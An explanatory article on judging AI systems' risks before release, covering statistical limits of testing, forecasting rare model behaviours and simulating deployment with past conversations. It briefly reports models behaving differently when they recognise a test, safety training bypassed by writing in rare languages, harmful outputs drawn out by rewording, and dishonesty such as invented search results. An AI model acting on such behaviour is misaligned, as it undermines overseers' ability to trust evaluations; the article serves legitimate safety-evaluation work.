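# Judging an AI system's risks before release and setting the minimum it must meet

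## What it means to judge an AI system's risks before release

A pre-release risk assessment is an attempt to work out what harm an AI system may do, and whether that harm is acceptable, before the public can use it. Developers do most of this work, sometimes with outside researchers, auditors or government bodies. The assessment ends in a decision to release the system, with or without restrictions, to delay it or to withhold it. Most of the vocabulary comes from older fields where people had to make the same kind of decision about aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants.

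### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is damage, such as an injury, a death or a financial loss. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose a chatbot that answers medical questions tends to quote adult doses when a parent asks about a child. That tendency is the hazard, and a poisoned child is the harm. The risk depends on how many parents ask, how many follow the answer, and how dangerous the medicine is. If nobody had access to the chatbot, the hazard would remain but the risk would be close to zero.

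Standards define risk differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 considers only the probability and severity of harm. AI safety work needs the narrower definition, because under the broader one the profits from a launch could offset an injury.

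A second distinction is between a model and a system. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. The system is the model together with its tools, filters, instructions and users. In the medical chatbot, the system would include the company's written instructions, a searchable drug database, and a filter that blocks certain answers. Another company might build a coding assistant on the same model with none of those parts. Applying a result about the model to a product therefore requires further argument. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a set of tests for effects on people, reports results for models reached through a programming interface in particular configurations. According to its limitations section, these should not be read as results about complete products.

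### Four things an assessment may describe

An assessment can describe what the model can do (its capability), what it tends to do when nobody forces the outcome (its propensity), how well the safeguards around it hold, and who will use it and how. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished capability from propensity in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and the distinction has since entered regulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to consider propensities as well as capabilities, along with "affordances", roughly what a model's surroundings allow it to do.

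Some invented figures for the medical chatbot show why all four matter. Suppose it receives 10,000 questions a day. On 2% of them the model cannot give a safe answer however skilfully anyone asks, which is a limit of capability. On another 3% it could answer well but tends not to, for example by reassuring a worried user who ought to see a doctor. Together these produce 500 unsafe answers a day. A filter stops half of them, and one in fifty of the people who receive the rest, or five people a day, acts on the advice without asking anyone else. Each later row of the table changes one of the four and keeps the other three fixed.

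| What changes | Unsafe answers a day | Answers that reach users | People who act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 500 | 250 | 5 |
| Capability: questions beyond the model fall from 2% to 1% | 400 | 200 | 4 |
| Propensity: avoidable bad answers rise from 3% to 8% | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Safeguards: the filter stops a tenth, not half | 500 | 450 | 9 |
| Users: clinicians use it, and one in 500 acts unchecked | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |

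The safeguard row is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that users can sometimes get past a model's safety training by writing in a language that was rare in its training data. A chatbot tested in English and sold worldwide might move from the first row to the fourth with no change to the model.

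The table covers only accidents. Greater capability can have the opposite effect on the risk of deliberate misuse. For example, a model that understands drug interactions better gives patients better answers, but it would also be more help to a poisoner. Whether a more capable model is safer or more dangerous therefore depends on the harm being assessed.

Real measurements seldom fit neatly into these categories. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports a study in which physicians put 222 patient questions to four public chatbots and judged the 888 answers. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe and 21.6% to 43.2% were problematic in some way. The chatbots are old now, so the rates are no guide to current ones, but they still illustrate what an unsafe-answer rate measures. It mixes capability with propensity,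 since a bad answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better. It also leaves out the last column of the table, because nobody in the study watched patients decide what to do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how people use AI in a given setting, and what follows over time, as a significant gap in present knowledge. It calls for tests of the whole system in its context of use.

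### Predict, specify, check

Judging a system before release takes three steps. The first is to predict which harms the system could cause in use, and how often. The second is to specify, before testing, the minimum acceptable property, which is a condition the system must meet to be released. The third is to check whether the system meets it.

For the chatbot, the developer might predict that the gravest likely harm is telling a user with a medical emergency that it can wait. The minimum could then be that the system tells the user to call an ambulance in at least 99% of conversations describing one of thirty listed emergencies. To check this, testers would run a large number of such conversations, using statistics to decide how many, and count how often the system does so. The result covers only the test conversations, and applying it to real patients requires another prediction. Even flawless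 testing can therefore miss an error in the developer's original prediction of harm.

Shevlane and colleagues gave an early and influential account of how tests should inform such decisions. They focused on extreme risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In their scheme, developers test a model for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully. The results go into a risk assessment, which informs decisions about whether to continue training, whether and how to deploy, what to report and how tightly to guard the model. Testing starts early, on smaller models that may give warning of what a larger one will do, and continues after release. As a rule of thumb, they suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own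 aims go wrong.

Shevlane and colleagues write that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay or pause a training run, but they don't settle how concerning is sufficient. Deciding that is the second step, and it needs separate work. They also set aside the risk that a model does an important job badly, which covers most of what could go wrong with a medical chatbot, because they think existing tests of accuracy and robustness suit it better.

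Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets the stated requirement, from validation, which is checking that the requirement was the right one. Suppose the developer had instead required 95% on a medical licensing exam, and the chatbot scored 97%. It would pass verification. But it might still handle patients poorly, because they do not ask exam questions. They leave out the symptom that matters, or ask about the wrong one. The requirement would then fail validation, and testing with more exam questions would not reveal the problem. The opposite also occurs. The ambulance requirement may be a good one that the system fails to meet. The developer has to change the requirement in the first case and the system in the second.

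### Why the minimum comes first

A developer who chooses the minimum after seeing the results is like a teacher who lowers the pass mark from 70 to 60 because the best student got 64. The students know no more than before, and a pass now shows only that the teacher wanted them to pass. The developer has stronger reasons to be lenient, because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. A developer may also lower the minimum in good faith, since once the results are known, there is nearly always a plausible argument that the failed test was too strict.

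Established risk management guards against this by having an organisation decide during planning how much risk it will accept, before it identifies or analyses any particular risk. Ziosi and colleagues set out this process from the international standards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, applies the idea to individual evaluations. Its checklist, meant for a report or a plan filed in advance, covers what would count as success and which outcomes would trigger which action, including "ship/no-ship".

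A rigid rule would go too far, though. If the exam contained a misprinted question, the teacher should strike it out, even after marking, because the misprint would be a fault whatever the scores were. A developer can likewise defend a late change to the minimum if the reason for it holds regardless of the result and the developer discloses the change. Ziosi and colleagues see a difficulty with the most advanced systems, which change so much that an organisation may not know enough at the outset to set its objectives well. Revising the minimum for the next release partly addresses that difficulty, but it does not help the present release.

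### Why a bridge or a drug is easier

AI systems lack several of the features that make it possible to judge a bridge or a drug before it is used. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge can carry from its drawings and the known strength of steel. A regulator approves a drug for stated conditions at stated doses, after trials in patients with those conditions.

The leading AI systems are general-purpose. People use the same chatbot to draft contracts, write software and discuss chest pain, so evaluators have no single intended use to test against. Ziosi and colleagues note that standards bodies wrote most existing AI risk standards for narrow systems. The first step in those standards is to identify what the system is for.

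An AI system's behaviour is also learned. Developers choose the data and the training objective, and the training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. The objective captures only part of what the developers want; predicting the next word, for example, is not the same as giving sound advice. Researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Mature safety-critical industries often work to a numerical reliability threshold, but according to Bengio and colleagues, nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Drugs are a closer comparison, because doctors use many whose mechanism is poorly understood and rely on trials instead.

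A drug stays the same after its trial, but an AI developer may retrain a model on data from its users or connect it to new tools within weeks of release. Shevlane and colleagues recommend repeating the whole assessment after large changes of this sort.

Finally, people other than the developer decide how a model is used. Companies adapt it and build it into products the developer never sees, and users prompt it in ways no tester tried. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps made it much better at some tasks. Any assessment made at its release would have understated what it could do. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but a new use does not usually give a drug a new ability.

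### The gap between tests and use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the ability they are named for, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, good scores, even on sound benchmarks, are weak evidence of what will happen when varied people use the system for their own purposes. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a system could fail. A separate difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested.

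Two of their examples concern medical advice. In one study, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

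The researchers in the first study measured the errors, so a suitable test could find them, even though the usual benchmarks were not suited to doing so. Bengio and colleagues therefore go further than the study supports when they take it to imply that some harms surface only in deployment. The second study is better evidence that some problems appear only in use, but it gives no rate of unsafe responses, so it does not show how large the gap between testing and use is. That gap does not always hide danger, since Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly cautions that weak tests create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

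Since nobody can test a model in every situation, Chan suggests testing the assessors instead, by having them predict evaluation results before anyone runs the evaluations. His proposal, *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In his main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator builds a second set of tests, with more varied inputs but the same category of task, and describes them to the developer, who cannot run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. A developer who does little better than chance has shown a poor grasp of how the model's behaviour carries over from one set of conditions to another, and the regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring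 or block the release.

Doing better than a coin toss is weak evidence that a developer can predict what its model can do. If the model succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks, a developer who answers "yes" every time scores 90% without demonstrating any ability to predict. Chan's appendix suggests a better test, in which the developer should out-predict a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Underestimating a dangerous capability harms society more than overestimating it, but a regulator that penalises only underestimates will give developers an incentive to exaggerate, so Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the answer.

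He acknowledges that checking how well developers predict test results may not be worth the effort. A developer unsure how far its results generalise could just run more tests, and if all developers predict badly, there is little point in examining them one by one. A developer that cannot predict the next set of tests probably cannot predict real use either, but success so far shows only an understanding of tests.

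## How much a clean test record proves

A clean test record is a run of tests in which nobody observed a failure. Developers often have one for the harms they worry about most, because they fix the failures they find and then test again. How much the record proves depends first on the number of tests. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 10,000.

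### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with an unknown probability p. The chance that a single test is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n tests in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. The borderline value solves the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

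The limit is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the clean record. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of test runs of that length would come out clean. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability also requires a view, formed before testing, of how likely different failure rates were.

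A thousand clean prompts give an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the failure rate. At that rate, a medical chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day could fail 30 times a day. A million clean conversations lower the limit to three in a million, but a service with a billion conversations a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

Testers can also start with a requirement and calculate how many tests they need. If a chatbot must tell users to call an ambulance in at least 99% of emergency conversations, about 300 clean conversations will show that it does. If testers allow one failure, they need about 473. Aviation regulators limit passenger aircraft to one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, a figure they derive from the accident rate they will accept. Showing by testing that aircraft meet this limit would take three billion clean flight-hours, or about 340 years with a thousand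 aircraft flying day and night.

### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation holds if the tests are a random sample of real use, each result is independent of the others, the system stays the same, and the testers recognise every failure. AI testing rarely meets all four conditions.

A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program has no reliability apart from the environment it works in. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one site to the other. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users write in a language that the testers never tried. A thousand clean prompts in other languages don't show how often the chatbot fails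 for those users. If every one of their conversations failed, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, nearly eight times the 0.3% limit that the rule of three gives. Testers can get closer to the real mix by replaying past users' conversations, but a new release may attract new uses. The rule also assumes that inputs are drawn at random, while an attacker searches for inputs that fail.

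Test results are not independent when the tests resemble one another. If testers produce 1,000 prompts by rewording 30 questions, and the wording never changes the outcome, they have only 30 independent results and an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out the extreme case, in which every later test gives the same result as the first. A program that fails once in 10,000 uses then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

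A clean test record also becomes weaker evidence when the system changes, because the tests were run on an earlier version. When a developer repairs a failure found in testing, the repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the resulting damage has no upper bound. The old record supports the new version only as far as one trusts the repair. That trust is hard to justify for a language model, because retraining it to remove one bad answer changes numbers that also affect its other answers.

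Finally, a person, a fixed rule or another model has to decide whether each output was a failure. Software engineers call this judge the test oracle. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the limit, to 6/n. An oracle that never catches one kind of failure, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose, provides no limit for that kind, however many tests are run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests affordable, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle had come to matter more. The same applies when AI developers generate a million test conversations and have a second model mark them.

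### Why testing runs out

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, how long it would take to test flight-control software as a black box, by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. They assumed the software must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to one failure in ten billion hours. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

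Developers also remove the faults they find during testing, which lowers the failure rate. Engineers fit curves called reliability growth models to this decline to estimate how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. By extending the trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years.

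Littlewood and Strigini explain that later bugs take so long to find because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get repaired, leaving faults that cause failures increasingly rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. They set this aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Language models fall between these cases. A developer can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for users, which makes large tests much more practical than they were for aircraft. But a popular model receives billions of queries a day, so even a million test conversations cover only a tiny part of a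 day's use. Someone must also judge the outputs, which Butler and Finelli warn can take much longer than producing them.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it as evidence comes in. They considered an observer who begins with no view about the failure rate and then watches a program run for T hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

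T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who claims better odds after a short test must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

Other kinds of evidence also give limited assurance. If a company's development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about the method, the same reasoning gives an 11-in-12 chance that the next will also be reliable enough. That leaves a 1-in-12 chance that a product meant to fail only once in a billion hours will fall short of that target. Adding a second safeguard has a similar weakness, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Two safeguards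 that each miss one attack in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million if they failed independently, but in experiments, separately written versions of a program gave much smaller gains than independence would.

Littlewood and Strigini's argument concerns what anyone can demonstrate before release, not whether very reliable software is possible. They cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but the evidence came from many copies in service. In 2011 they corrected two misreadings. They had never proposed a universal limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. They also rejected the argument that certifiers may leave out numerical requirements because nobody can prove they have been met. If nobody can demonstrate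 that a system meets a requirement, the options are to release it with limited confidence, to withhold it, or to openly adopt a looser requirement as a decision about acceptable risk. The general safety standard IEC 61508 does not resolve this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

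### Driverless cars and the value of prior evidence

Road deaths are frequent enough for a demonstration by testing to seem possible. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance that a driverless car must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), citing two of the organisation's researchers, says that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to build a long enough record without a death. Injuries are much easier to test for. They occurred about 77 times per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence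 about deaths before the cars go on sale.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with what engineers knew beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify such a detailed belief, and when a test produces no failures, the details can determine the result. In the conservative version, assessors state only what they can defend, and the calculation uses the belief consistent with that statement that is least favourable to the system.

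Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose that before road testing an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The method makes the least favourable assumption about the remaining 10%, which is that the car's death rate is just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Roughly doubling the odds in this way takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is only 10% sure before testing starts with odds of 1 to 9, which must be multiplied by 171, and that takes 476 million miles.

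So the method can require more or less driving than Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The result depends heavily on the assessor's prior belief. An assessor who began 95% sure would need no road miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high initial confidence could come from a simple, separate safety system that stops the car, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. Simulation and evidence of how similarly verified systems later performed could add to that confidence. General-purpose AI systems have few parts that simple. A fixed cap on what an AI agent can spend might be simple enough, but a filter that is itself a trained network would not.

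A software update can require many more miles of testing. Suppose the first version of the car has completed its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the second is no more dangerous. The second version still needs about 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the first version and the assessor has said only that the second is probably no worse.

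Salako and Zhao extend the method to an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In one of their examples, the assessor allows a 5% chance that successes come in clusters. As clean tests accumulate, the conservative confidence in the software rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. This is because even a good program that fails once in a million uses ought to fail somewhere in ten million independent tests. If no failure appears, it becomes more likely that the tests were too easy or the oracle was missing failures. The decline is a worst-case result, and Salako and Zhao's preliminary work suggests that it matters less if the assessor also allows that the software may have no faults. Still, it is a good reason to plant some known failures among the tests and check whether the oracle detects them.

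### A good average and an unusual road

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. That is less than a tenth of the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. At the 2013 American rates, human drivers would have had only about a one-in-five chance of a death over 20 million miles, so a record without one would prove little. They would have had about 15 injuries, so injury counts become informative much sooner. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but those are evidence only to the extent that one trusts the simulator.

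Even a record long enough to establish the average risk can leave an unusual situation almost untested. Suppose a fleet drives the full 275 million miles without a death, and one mile in 100,000 runs through a road closure. Even if all 2,750 or so of those miles were free of failures, by the rule of three the cars could still fail as often as once every 900 miles or so in those conditions. A count of deaths might not reveal the problem, since driving into a closure often causes no harm. Cars running the same software are also likely to make the same mistake at the same barrier, whereas human drivers may make more mistakes overall but vary more in the mistakes they make.

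The average is still the right number for estimating how many people will be hurt. If the cars are safer than human drivers on average, a regulator who kept them off every road until they could handle every closure would accept more injuries in the meantime. RAND argued similarly in 2016 that early use might save more lives overall, and added that public anger over a crash could halt the industry. But deciding where the cars may drive requires results for each kind of road. With those, a regulator could, for example, keep the cars off freeways and still allow them on city streets.

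### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A mile of driving shows only whether a crash happened, but testers of a language model can also measure how likely each query is to cause a failure. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may bring a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Suppose testers put 1,000 queries to each of two models, once per query, and both models refuse every time. The rule of three gives both the same upper limit on the failure rate. Yet the worst query might have a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding against the first model and a one-in-fifty chance against the second.

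Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries of the same kind. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities, so that a trend among them becomes visible. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set. For each, they work out S, the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and they fit a straight line to the logarithm of S:

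log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The reason for using a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line here. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, and they support this assumption by analogy with trends in model training and by checking the forecasts.

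To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score that only one query in n reaches. There S = 1/n, so log S = −log n. Substituting this into the line and solving gives

score = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints log n − b at this step, which is apparently a sign error. The last step converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−score)).

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Two points are enough to draw a line, although the real method uses ten. On that line, each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.405 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −log p by two-thirds.

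| Queries | −log p | Score | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 queries, one is forecast to cause a failure about once in sixty attempts, and a persistent user could easily try it that many times.

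The last column of the table is what Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk. A second measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.4 billion would succeed more than half the time, though that extends the line much further than anyone has checked. The third measure, aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one bad output when each of n queries runs once:

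1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is tiny. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

### How well the forecasts did

In the main experiments, a model wrote up to 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders (a factor of about 250) for the bell curve.

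They also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in absolute terms, but a developer who relied on a single forecast could still be badly wrong.

The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Its advantage was largest for behaviour frequency, where it missed by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell curve missed by more than three. The bell curve relies mainly on typical queries, so it is poorly suited to predicting exceptional ones.

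These results come from favourable conditions. The small and large sets of queries came from the same source, so the method accounts for a larger number of queries but assumes they are of the same kind. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would take six. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries can tilt it.

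### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are slow to estimate by repeated sampling because a one-in-a-million behaviour appears only about once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by calculating how likely the model was to produce one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe, but this misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In three out of four cases, those forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

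Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure the probability of any harmful answer with fewer samples. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sample from that version and correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples then estimates the original's true rate. In their tests, this matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

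Their experiments also show that one answer per query reveals little. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without trying to trick it. When they took only the answer built from the model's most likely words, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had done so at least once. Wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, another small model, Phi-4, had an estimated harm probability of about one in a million. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%.

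Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than forecasting real use, because they split the requests at random and nearly every original question probably had rewordings in both groups. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. The experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. A second model decided which answers were harmful, so the estimates leave out any kind of harm it cannot recognise.

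## Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use

Most release decisions depend on an inference: the system behaved well in tests, so it will behave well in use. However many clean tests there are, the inference can fail in two ways. Suppose testers sort a system's inputs into k kinds. Let w be the share of inputs that are of each kind, and f the share of those on which the system fails. The overall failure rate is

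w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

The tests may not match the operational profile, which is the set of shares (w) in use. The failure rates (f) may also differ between tests and use, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Suppose a medical chatbot fails on 1% of clearly worded questions and 11% of rambling ones. It will fail 2% of a test in which nine in ten questions are clearly worded, but 6% of the time in use if half of real patients' questions are rambling. A tester who learns the real mix can correct for this by reweighting the existing results. Reweighting does not help if the chatbot also answers better when a question looks like part of a test, because the 1% and 11% then understate how often it fails in use.

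### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, built a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model cannot detect whether it is being tested, so any difference between its behaviour in tests and in use must have another cause.

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for testing medical AI before use, treats Epic's sepsis model as the standard example of a gap between performance in tests and in use. The model had passed internal benchmarks, but when Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in 2021, they found an AUROC of only 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised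 alerts on 18% of all stays, so patients with sepsis were less than twice as likely to set off an alert as patients in general. Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023.

Medical models usually reach hospitals based on one accuracy figure. Developers calculate it from records they set aside before training, which come from the same source as the training data. Another hospital may report a blood test in different units or record diagnoses in less detail, and its patients may be older or sicker. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a second model, for severe bleeding after childbirth, that had performed well until researchers tried it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Its AUROC there was 0.60, and it rose to 0.75 after they refitted the model to local data. This improvement suggests that local differences caused much of the poor performance. The sepsis figures alone are not enough to support that conclusion,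 because the original tests may have been weak.

Hospitals also choose how high a score must be to trigger an alert. Bellibatlu and colleagues analysed about 99,000 records of American patients with diabetes and found that moving this threshold changed the decision for up to 49% of patients. Test results at one threshold may therefore be a poor guide to how the system behaves in a hospital that uses another.

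### Simulating a release with past conversations

Outside validation is fairly simple for a sepsis model, because researchers can try it at another hospital. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent, but its developer does have a record of what people asked the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI used such records to forecast how its new models would behave. Their method has five steps:

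1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and freeze them. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast for real use.
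5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The messages are a random sample, so each kind of request appears about as often as it does in use, and testers do not have to guess which situations will cause trouble. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how users would react to the new model over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement.

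The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The team tracked 20 behaviours: eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine others that were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The sample left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of the models' use.

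For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that simulation would forecast better than assuming each behaviour stays as common as it was with the preceding model, GPT-5.2. The second was that simulation would forecast better than using OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

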